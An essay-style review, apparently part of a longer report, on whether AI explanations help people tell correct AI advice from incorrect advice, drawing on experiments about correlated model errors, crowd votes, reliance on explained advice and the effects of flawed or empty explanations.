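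All this assumes that the adviser doesn't share the misconception. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that. The researchers asked 18 language models to judge whether news headlines were real, as people had done with the same headlines in an earlier experiment. Half of the headlines were genuine. In the other half, the researchers had swapped the groups, so that a report that men felt better off than women became a report of the reverse. People tended to find good news about white Americans more believable than the same news about Black Americans, and so did the models. An adviser with the same bias as its users can't correct it, and will give them reasons to keep it.

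### Do shared sources really produce shared mistakes?

How often people make correlated errors is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people see each other's answers. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, to support the point that social influence reduces independence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people who learn what others have estimated usually move towards the more common values. If the crowd's initial estimates were biased, its answers then cluster more tightly around the wrong value, and the narrower range looks like agreement.

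Narrowing the range of a group's estimates doesn't always make them worse. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four sets of experimental data covering 2,885 people. They found that whether influence helped or harmed a crowd depended jointly on how its members' first estimates were distributed and how centralised the influence was, meaning how far it came from a few people whom everyone else could see. Earlier work had reached conflicting conclusions because it considered only the network. These experiments used numerical estimates, which can move closer together without changing the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. But an AI adviser with millions of users is an extremely centralised source, so the distribution of first opinions should matter for its users too, as it does in the worked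 example.

Members of the public do not all use the same chatbot, which might seem to restore some independence. It restores less than the number of products suggests. Abels and Lenaerts measured how far pairs of judges made the same mistakes with a standard index, Yule's Q:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / (both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right)

Each term is a count of headlines. Q is 0 when the two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when at least one judge is never the only one to get a headline right. The average was 0.387 between people and 0.855 between language models. If two judges each got 40 out of 100 questions wrong, they could share at most 40 errors. They would share 16 if their errors were unrelated, about 21 at the human average, and about 29 at the models' average.

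Averaging therefore helped the models less than it helped people. Groups of eight people reached 61.1% accuracy, up from 55% for individuals, while groups of eight models reached 65.2%, up from 61%. The difference between these gains, about six points and about four, is modest. Altered headlines about gender gave a clearer sign of shared error. Only a minority of the models had a statistically significant bias on these headlines, but the models' average had one, because averaging doesn't remove a slight bias that most of the models share.

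The experiment used a single collection of headlines, and the models are now old. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 72%. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on such a task, but their remaining mistakes could be either more or less similar across models. Users who check one chatbot's answer against another's still have reason not to treat the second answer as fully independent.

Readers can also add shared mistakes of their own. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, many participants agreed on a wrong account of how a model had reasoned. The researchers took two models' written reasoning on simple school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. Participants had to pick, from four candidates, the sentence whose removal caused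 the change.

In one example, a model working on a problem about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four earlier sentences offered as options, the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have written something else at that point. Most readers would probably look for a sentence that gives the distance, and one of the other options does.

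Individuals chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, nor did a scientific background or familiarity with AI reasoning. But they agreed with each other far more than chance would explain, often on a wrong option, because they read the same text with the same habits, which suit human writing better than a model's reasoning. The result shows that an interpretation of an AI's reasoning can be popular for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, though readers may do much better at judging whether a model's conclusion is true.

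### Why the vote itself gives little warning

People could protect themselves from correlated errors by giving less weight to agreement among people who share a source. *Too Good to be True* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2020) tested whether people do something similar. According to its preregistered plan, participants saw three balls drawn from an urn and had to decide whether the urn was red or blue. Three in every five balls in the urn matched its colour. In one version, if the urn was red, all three balls drawn would be blue half the time.

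With this catch, three blue balls are evidence for a red urn. A blue urn yields three blue balls with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and a red urn with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.532, so red is the better guess and has a 71% chance of being right. Two blue balls and one red ball mean that the catch did not operate, and they make blue 75% likely. A person who treats the three balls as independent will choose blue after seeing three blue balls and be right only 29% of the time. Some participants decided alone, and others decided in groups of three, where each person saw one ball and could report its colour before they voted.

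The published paper, *Too Good to Be True* (2026), reports poor performance overall and only small differences in accuracy between individuals and groups. Sasahara and colleagues summarise the finding as individuals and small groups "often treating correlated signals as independent". Participants had the rules of the urn in their instructions, but someone reading a poll or counting a committee's votes usually has no description of how the voters' opinions are connected, and is therefore less likely to notice the correlation.

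The same mistake would be serious in the illustrative vote. Suppose the 101 people have all seen explained advice and split 59 to 42, and nothing else favours either answer. An observer who thinks the voters judged independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, will multiply the odds by 0.6/0.4 for each of the 17 votes in the margin, and conclude that the odds are nearly a thousand to one that the 59 are right.

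An observer who knows about the adviser will reach the opposite conclusion. The typical result is about 73 to 28 when the advice is right and 59 to 42 when it is wrong, so a 59 to 42 split suggests that the advice was wrong. On the numbers in the example, there is about a 94% chance that the 59 are mistaken. Both observers see the same count, but to interpret it correctly they need to know that the voters shared an adviser, how accurate it was and how many people it tends to convert.

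## Do explanations help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice?

Explanations usually don't help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In most experiments, people who get explanations follow the AI's advice more often whether it is right or wrong, and their decisions are about as accurate as they are without explanations. The exceptions are mostly tasks where the explanation gives people a quick way to check the answer, such as a path drawn through a maze. In all the experiments in this section, people decided separately, so the results are evidence about crowds, not about groups that discuss their decisions.

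A majority vote can be much more accurate if explanations help people spot the adviser's mistakes. In the illustrative vote among 101 people, explained advice was equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong, and the majority's accuracy fell from 98% to 81%. If explained advice had still converted 30% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right, but nobody when it was wrong, individual accuracy would have been about 70%, and the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

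Designers hope that explanations will help users notice mistaken verdicts, because the reasons given for them may look odd. The 2023 health experiment gave little support to that hope, but its plausible explanations were for conclusions chosen in advance. Users might notice more mistakes when an AI adviser explains its own honest verdicts.

### Better answers without better judgement

Many early studies did find that people made better decisions with explained advice than on their own. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed these studies and noticed that the AI was nearly always more accurate than the people it advised. Four of their examples show the pattern:

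| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews (first study) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake reviews (second study) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In the first study, a person who copied the AI's verdict on every review would have scored 87%, while the participants, who also used their own judgement, scored 74.6%. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that people learned to recognise the AI's mistakes, because they may have just copied it more often.

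Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the adviser is right a share a of the time. An explanation makes people r points more likely to follow correct advice and w points more likely to follow incorrect advice. Then

change in accuracy = a × r − (1 − a) × w

If an AI adviser is right 80% of the time, and explanations make people ten percentage points more likely to follow both its correct and its incorrect advice, their accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, even though they are no better at telling the two apart.

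Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's, so that participants would gain little by copying it. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the logic-heavy admission test for American law schools. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers also paid a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which nobody could earn by just copying the AI.

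Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's verdict with its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. Each condition had about 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the phrases that supported the verdict. For the LSAT, it was an argument of a sentence or two. One of the researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote equally concise ones for the wrong answers, so some participants read plausible but wrong explanations written by a person.

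On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence score raised their accuracy to 89%, which was also higher than the AI's own. When highlighted phrases were added as an explanation, their accuracy was 88%. The AI's advice improved accuracy on all three tasks, by a fifth on the LSAT, but adding explanations made no significant difference on any of them.

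On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two changes roughly cancelled, so overall accuracy changed little. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasons did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes about books for themselves. Participants were shown the correct answer after every review, so they could learn that the AI made obvious errors and trust it less.

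The comparison group in this experiment received the AI's advice with a confidence score, and the result shows that explanations added little beyond that score. Explanations might add more to advice that comes without one.

The researchers also tested an explanation meant to make people more cautious. When the AI's confidence in its verdict on a review was below about 89%, the display highlighted the evidence for both answers instead of only one. People agreed with the AI less often on these uncertain cases, but they were no more accurate overall. This is partly because the uncertain half of each set of 50 reviews contained 18 correct verdicts as well as seven of the AI's eight mistakes. Anyone who treated the warning as a reason to disagree would have corrected seven answers but got 18 others wrong. People who responded by looking harder at the review still had to work out the answer alone.

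Participants liked the explanations more than the results justified. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it included highlights hand-picked by a researcher, compared with 57% when it showed only the AI's confidence. The gaps were similar on the other two tasks. A company that asked its users whether explanations helped would get positive answers even if their decisions had not improved.

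### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Weld, one of the researchers behind that experiment, later proposed a reason for such disappointing results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer, and that checking the answer this way must take less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

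Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI says that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. A person who gets only that verdict must either trust it or search the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. Answers are also easy to check in a large family of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete. One is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous amount of work, but anyone can quickly check a finished one.

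Highlighted phrases in a review don't let readers check the AI's answer without doing the whole task themselves. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that mistakes a hostile film review for a favourable one and highlights the sentences that praise the special effects and the theme. Those sentences are in the review, and they are positive, but the reader has to read to the end to discover that the critic thought the film was terrible.

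An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its explanations. Fok and Weld describe an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let people recognise when it is right. Avery, who classifies 80% of images correctly without help, accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the remaining images alone. Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who starts at 50%, reaches 55%. If they couldn't check the AI's answers, they would do best to ignore them.

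On this view, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A complete list of a model's numerical weights could be perfectly faithful and still give a reader no practical way to tell whether a particular answer is right.

They compared their idea with 29 results from earlier research. They judged that the explanations let people check the answer in five of these results but not in the other 24. In 21 of the 24, people with explained advice did not do better than both the AI alone and people working alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only a verdict and a confidence score. In all five results where the explanations allowed checking, people with advice did better than both. Those five involved mazes, trivia questions, questions answerable from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

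The theory matches the results perfectly, but this calls for some caution because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and some of the classifications could have gone the other way. They count a written argument for a trivia answer as checkable but one for an LSAT answer as uncheckable, though a patient reader can test the logic line by line. A stronger test would vary the effort needed to check explanations within one task and predict the result in advance.

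In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the lead author of the maze study, Vasconcelos, describes an earlier experiment on reading comprehension. People could check the AI by doing the reading themselves or by studying its summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people accepted the AI's decision without doing either. If effort is the obstacle, making people more suspicious of AI will help less than giving them something short to check.

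Two results fit the theory less well. The highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues and the highlighted phrases in the book reviews both seemed to help people a little, although neither lets a reader verify the answer. Both results may be due to chance, but it is also possible that explanations can help by directing people's attention to the right part of a text. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) also cites an experiment at a public art festival as a sign that the effect depends on the task. In that experiment, explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

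An explanation can also let people confirm a correct answer without letting them rule out an incorrect one. A valid path proves that a maze has a route, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They predict that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help people much, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would. Even then, a reader could only compare the lengths of the paths shown, and would have to search the maze to be sure that the AI had not missed a shorter one.

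For some questions, people have no way to check the AI's advice. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical files, one of whom later repays while the other defaults. An AI that gives both the same verdict must be wrong about one of them, and no explanation drawn from the files could help a loan officer tell which. The usual measures still count it as an error of reliance when the officer follows the wrong verdict. Fok and Weld would prefer to judge people by their strategy, which is sound if they follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60% of the time and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time is behaving sensibly, even when the advice is wrong.

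That is a fair way to judge a person, but the result of a vote depends on how many voters are right. Voters who sensibly follow the same adviser can still all be wrong at once.

### Do more persuasive explanations improve decisions?

Marusich and colleagues tested written explanations on two tasks with this kind of built-in uncertainty. They recruited 320 people online and assigned half to each task. One group read facts about a person, such as age, education and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than a certain amount. The other group read about a student's family, health and study habits, and predicted whether the student passed a class. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, also gave a prediction each time. It was right about three-quarters of the time on incomes and two-thirds of the time on students.

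A quarter of the participants in each task saw only the prediction. The others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, which encouraged people to read it. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct. The model generated explanations for its own predictions, so when it was wrong, participants read plausible but wrong explanations that nobody had designed to deceive them.

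Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. They found no detectable difference in accuracy between the four groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, but only the neutral explanations produced a clear increase. The persuasive ones had a slightly weaker effect that was not statistically significant, and the effect of the extremely persuasive ones seemed weaker still. Those texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading them, although timing began only when the whole text had appeared.

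It is puzzling that people could follow a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. By the formula above, if an AI is right 70% of the time and people become ten percentage points more likely to follow both its correct and its incorrect verdicts, accuracy should rise by 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points. Accuracy would stay the same only if following increased more than twice as much for incorrect verdicts as for correct ones.

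Marusich and colleagues found signs that people were best at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones when they saw no explanation. People in every group followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones. But in the groups that saw explanations, people's rate of following incorrect predictions rose at least as much as their rate of following correct ones, and sometimes more. The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30.0% with the prediction alone and 31.2% with neutral explanations, but fell to 22.5% with persuasive explanations and 23.8% with extremely persuasive ones.

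The evidence that explanations increased reliance is fairly good, because the researchers had planned that test. The evidence that they reduced discernment is weaker, because the researchers looked for this effect only after seeing the other results, and the differences in who beat the AI could easily be due to chance. Individual discernment is also hard to measure when each participant saw only about five or six incorrect predictions. The experiment could also have missed a rise in accuracy of a point or two, which is all the formula predicts if people became a few points more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Explanations may therefore have increased reliance while hardly changing discernment.

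GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. The researchers also generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough to expect similar results, but did not show them to participants.

Three of the same researchers had more success with showing people how uncertain a prediction was. In their experiment, published in 2024, people made better decisions when they saw this information than when they saw the prediction alone. Uncertainty varies from case to case, so people can use it to judge when to be careful. A language model's written explanation is a less reliable guide, because it can sound just as confident when the verdict is uncertain as when it is not.

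### A field experiment with real proposals

Predicting a stranger's income is an artificial task with little at stake. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied people doing real work for MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals from a competition on fair access to health care and decided which should advance. They made 3,002 decisions, some without AI, some with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and written reasons.

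People with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Explanations increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than recommendations alone. People complied more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria. The researchers suspect that evaluators treated a coherent story as a sign of a good judgement.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier working paper on the same experiment, compares results for objective and subjective criteria. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on an objective criterion, evaluators followed explained and bare recommendations about equally often. On subjective criteria, they followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than bare ones. This is roughly what Fok and Weld's theory would predict. Evaluators can check the proposal to see whether it meets a factual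 requirement, so the AI's reasons add little, but a well-written argument has more room to influence them on whether an idea is promising, because they can't look that up. However, the experiment was not designed to test that theory, and subjective criteria differ from objective ones in other ways.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about whether explained advice was better than no advice. The 2025 paper reports that people screened better with AI advice, explained or not, than they did alone. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". If Wright's account is right, adding reasons cancelled the benefit of the advice. The accounts agree that explained recommendations were no better than bare ones, which is the more important comparison here.

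Wright also describes how the reasons did harm. Evaluators became particularly willing to follow a recommendation to reject, even a mistaken one, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person notices that the AI is wrong and decides against it. An organisation that keeps people in the process to catch the AI's mistakes would therefore catch fewer of them.

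In this experiment, however, a decision counts as wrong if the panel disagreed with it. Evaluators can't check the answer directly, as they could by following the line through the maze, and an idea that experts like can still fail. The harm also depends on which mistakes matter most. A competition loses good ideas when its evaluators reject too much, whereas a bank checking for fraud might want its staff to be more cautious.

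### Expertise, and the moment at which advice arrives

The working paper found the same effects among the 72 experts and 156 non-experts who served as evaluators at MIT Solve. But it counted people as experts if they were connected with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers. These people know how the competition works, but they may know no more than the others about a new medical device, so the result is little evidence of whether specialists would see through bad reasons.

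The working paper suggests that experience with AI protects people better than knowledge of the subject. Its evidence is that evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective reason for rejection were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when it had given an explanation. In the Foster School of Business interview *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux describes questioning and verifying AI output as a skill people can learn. That is plausible, but clicking is a poor measure of that skill, because someone who already disagrees with a recommendation may click around to find support for overruling it.

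Medicine offers a better test because doctors have expertise in the question they are deciding. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared how primary care physicians and lay people judged medical images with an AI's help. The study indicates that explanations can do more harm than good in some situations, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

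Knowledge can also lead people to reject advice. MIT Sloan describes a study of product allocators, employees who decide where a company's stock goes. When an algorithm that followed explicit rules made a surprising suggestion, the allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong, and so accepted fewer of its suggestions. They believed they understood the algorithm, and often made up explanations for what it did. Giving people reasons therefore does not always make them rely on advice more. An explicit rule gives experienced staff something specific to dispute, which a fluently written explanation may not.

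Timing may also matter. Fok and Weld report that explanations can anchor people who see them before forming their own view, so that they start from the AI's answer and adjust it too little. The experiments by Bansal and by Marusich showed the advice together with the question, so they recorded no first answers and cannot be used to estimate the conversion rate used earlier to calculate when a majority reverses. People who answer first can still be swayed by bad reasons, as they were in the 2023 health experiment.

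Asking people to decide first is one of several methods researchers call cognitive forcing, because they make users think before accepting an answer. Another is to show evidence for and against each option without recommending any. Fok and Weld warn that these methods take time and effort, and that users may dislike them. They expect the methods to work well with explanations that are easy to verify, since people who have to think about an answer will do so more willingly if they can check it quickly.

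### What makes an explanation useful

Readers can check an explanation only if they also know what would count as a correct answer. Everyone knows that a path through a maze can't cross a wall, but to check an AI's reading of a prostate scan, a person must know where the prostate is and what a tumour looks like. The same explanation can therefore help a specialist catch a mistake while giving a lay reader only a reason to agree with the AI.

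An explanation might also help by revealing that something has gone badly wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung, which should worry a doctor. They think such cases are rare, because an AI often makes a mistake for a believable reason. The AI's verdict can also be right even when its reason is bad.

In an experiment described in McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an AI read 134,436 biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read biographies, saw the words behind the AI's recommendations, and decided whether to overrule it. They overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often when those words concerned gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they concerned the job, such as "research" or "schools". Participants reasonably suspected gender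 bias, but that didn't tell them whether a particular prediction was wrong, and they were no more accurate when they overruled the AI for that reason.

People often ask chatbots factual questions, and an explanation can make the answer easy to check or not help at all. Fok and Weld use the question of where Albert Einstein was born. If the AI answers "Ulm" and shows a passage from a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer by reading one sentence. A paragraph the AI wrote about Einstein's family would not let the reader do this, even if it were well written. The plausible explanation of "cough CPR" in the 2023 experiment also gave readers no way to check the answer.

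## What does a visibly poor explanation do to good and bad advice?

When people notice a flaw in an explanation, they tend to follow the advice less, whether the advice is right or wrong. Many flaws have no such effect because readers miss them. The experiments in this section all measured individual responses, and none counted votes.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that a bad explanation can make users doubt output that would have helped them, and that an explanation that fits a doctor's existing beliefs can lead the doctor to accept flawed treatment advice. People may also notice that the adviser has given a reason but barely read it.

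A visible flaw is a better warning when flaws accompany wrong verdicts more often than right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser is right on 80 questions out of 100, and that readers see flaws in 10% of its explanations for right verdicts and 40% of those for wrong ones. They will see flaws in eight explanations of each kind, so anyone who is right more than half the time alone would do better to ignore the adviser on those 16 questions. But if 20% of explanations are flawed whether the verdict is right or wrong, someone who rejects every verdict with a flawed explanation will reject 16 right ones and four wrong ones.

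### Do people read the reason at all?

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) provides the best-known evidence that people respond to the mere presence of a reason. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and the rest heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

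| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and her colleagues think people were habitually agreeing to any request that came with something that sounded like a reason. For large favours, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. The real one seemed to help, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People apparently paid more attention to what the experimenter said when the favour was larger.

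The result for small favours comes from groups of about 15 people, and it may not be reliable. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports further studies that used the same method. Two of them, with 42 and 96 people, repeated the original requests and did not reproduce the result. In another, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason.

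*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in information technology used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group of ten got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and the last got real ones, which described what the app calculated and how certain it was.

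Two of the ten people given no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and all ten given real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people chose it in each of the two groups given explanations, and nobody chose it in the group given none.

However, the explanation for the meals did contain some new information. Its reason, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", was worthless, but it also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Three others rejected the salad because they found the information insufficient to override her preferences. These participants seem to have read the text and weighed it rather than agreeing out of habit. With ten people per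 group, the study is better evidence that empty reasons can raise trust than that they change decisions.

In the 2023 health experiment, visibly irrelevant advice about soda swayed fewer people than a verdict given without a reason. This is also evidence against the idea that adding any reason makes advice more persuasive.

### Irrelevant reasons for correct answers

*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting bad explanations by their coherence with the advice and their relevance to the case. Suppose an AI classifies an X-ray as showing a fracture. Its explanation is incoherent if it describes healthy bone, because that contradicts the diagnosis. It is irrelevant if it points to a part of the image unrelated to the fracture. An explanation can also have both faults.

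Incoherence is easier to see than irrelevance, since a reader only has to compare the explanation with the AI's decision. Cabitza and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations that contradicted an AI's decisions put users in a worse mood and lowered their opinion of the system. Their own experiment tested explanations that were coherent but irrelevant.

The researchers gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 fairly hard logic puzzles and a simulated version of ChatGPT. The simulated AI solved 13 puzzles correctly but gave misleading explanations for six of them. Its six wrong answers also came with misleading explanations. To build trust, the researchers made the first nine answers correct.

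In one puzzle, the AI correctly said that the word to discard was "flowers", but explained that the remaining words were colours, when in fact they were all names of flowers. Words such as "rose" and "violet" are both, so a student could easily accept the explanation without noticing that it was irrelevant. The researchers meant these explanations to look plausible, so the experiment is better evidence about irrelevant explanations than about visibly poor ones.

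When the AI's answer was correct, the students did much worse if its explanation was misleading. A randomly chosen student's score on the well-explained puzzles would be higher than another student's score on the badly explained ones about 79% of the time. The effect was largest for the weakest students. Confidence did not fall significantly, although with 22 students a modest fall could have gone undetected. Each puzzle had only one kind of explanation, so differences between the puzzles could have affected the result, but the badly explained puzzles were easier.

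The result is odd, because the AI's answer to these puzzles was correct. Students who followed the advice would have got them right, so some must have rejected it. Cabitza and colleagues say that bad explanations make people wary of good advice, which they call the "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI). But they also say that the students seemed satisfied with the explanations and did not suspect anything. Wary students would probably have been less confident, and satisfied ones would have copied the correct answer. Perhaps some students believed the false rule in the explanation, applied it to the four options themselves and confidently chose a different answer, but the experiment did not test this.

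A student who could spot every misleading explanation would have had good reason to be wary of the answers that came with one. Only six of those twelve answers were correct, compared with all seven of the answers with a good explanation. People who tried such puzzles without AI got slightly more than half of them wrong, so an answer with a misleading explanation was hardly more reliable than a student working alone.

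### Mismatched pictures and false sentences

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) separately varied whether an AI's verdict was correct and whether its explanation was correct. Their 136 participants, most of whom knew something about birds, each identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then after seeing the AI's verdict and explanation. The verdict was right for six birds and wrong for six, and three of the explanations in each group were incorrect. A test beforehand classified 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts.

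Some participants saw one-sentence explanations, such as "this is a bird with a yellow belly". A sentence counted as incorrect if it contained a factual error about the species the AI had named, such as saying that a Cerulean Warbler has a grey head. Other participants saw three pictures without species names, which were the ones the AI's software found most similar to the photograph. These counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one the AI had named. For example, the pictures for a correctly identified Nashville Warbler showed three other species.

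People were less likely to follow good advice when the pictures did not match the AI's verdict. Among non-experts who had first answered wrongly, the share who switched to the AI's correct answer was 26 percentage points lower. Among experts, it was 16 points lower, but this difference could more easily be due to chance.

When the AI's advice was wrong, mismatched pictures helped bird experts keep a correct first answer. They did so 57% of the time, compared with 29% when all three pictures showed the species that the AI had wrongly named. Matching pictures apparently looked like good evidence for the wrong bird, even to experts. Mismatched pictures did not help non-experts in this way.

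One of the examples may explain the difference. The AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three of its pictures showed Tennessee Warblers. An expert could recognise them and see that the AI was wrong, while a non-expert would see three birds that looked like the one in the photograph and might take them as support for the AI's answer.

Mismatched pictures were also inconsistent with the bird in the photograph more often when the advice was right (90% of cases) than when it was wrong (40%). The most obvious flaws therefore appeared more often with good advice, whereas a useful warning would appear more often with bad advice. But the researchers chose the examples by hand, so these percentages don't show how often such flaws occur in ordinary use.

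False sentences did not significantly change how often experts or non-experts followed the AI. Morrison and colleagues note that their sentences were short and could describe several species, so a wrong detail may not have stood out. They also varied the wording, from "might be" to "definitely", and found that this made no difference to reliance. They caution against comparing pictures and sentences directly, since the two give people different information.

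Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it had been while they used it. If that low opinion lasts, one bad explanation could lead people to discount the system's next verdict even when it is correct.

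People may also learn something false from a poor explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Incorrect written explanations made them less accurate both while they had the AI and when they later did the task alone.

When a poor explanation spoils good advice, it matters most to a crowd whose majority starts out wrong. If 40% of people are initially right about a yes-or-no question, correct advice must convert more than one in six of the others to produce a correct majority. The mismatched pictures lowered the conversion rate by 26 points for non-experts. A flaw with that effect would prevent a correct majority if the rate would otherwise have been below about 43%.

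### What can a reader without subject knowledge notice?

A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still check whether the explanation supports the verdict and whether it contradicts itself. Sometimes the reader can also compare it with the case. If the explanation mentions a grey head and the bird in the photograph has a blue one, the reader can see the problem without knowing anything about warblers. An interface could make these checks easier by showing the verdict, the explanation and the relevant part of the case side by side.

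Readers can spot an empty reason by asking whether it would support the opposite verdict equally well. For example, "Since it was calculated by the algorithm" could equally well support recommending a steak or a salad. But the explanation in the flowers puzzle would pass this test, because if the other words had only been colours, "flowers" would have been the odd one out. A reader can catch that mistake only by thinking of another way to group the words.

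Asking for a second explanation may occasionally help. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* points out that explanations can change even when the data and the model stay the same. If two explanations of the same verdict contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but agreement proves little, since a system can repeat a false claim.

Baer and colleagues show that it is hard to notice a partly wrong explanation when you can't rely on knowledge or intuition. They gave 200 people graphs of artificial data and highlighted the part that supposedly determined a simulated AI's decision. For each person, the highlighting overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions in 20 more rounds without feedback.

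Participants predicted the AI less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well. Participants' ratings of their experience afterwards were related to their accuracy only if the highlighting had been fully correct, so people with flawed explanations could not rely on their impressions to tell whether they had understood. The experiment did not measure whether people would follow the AI's advice, but it suggests that a feeling of understanding is a poor test of an explanation.

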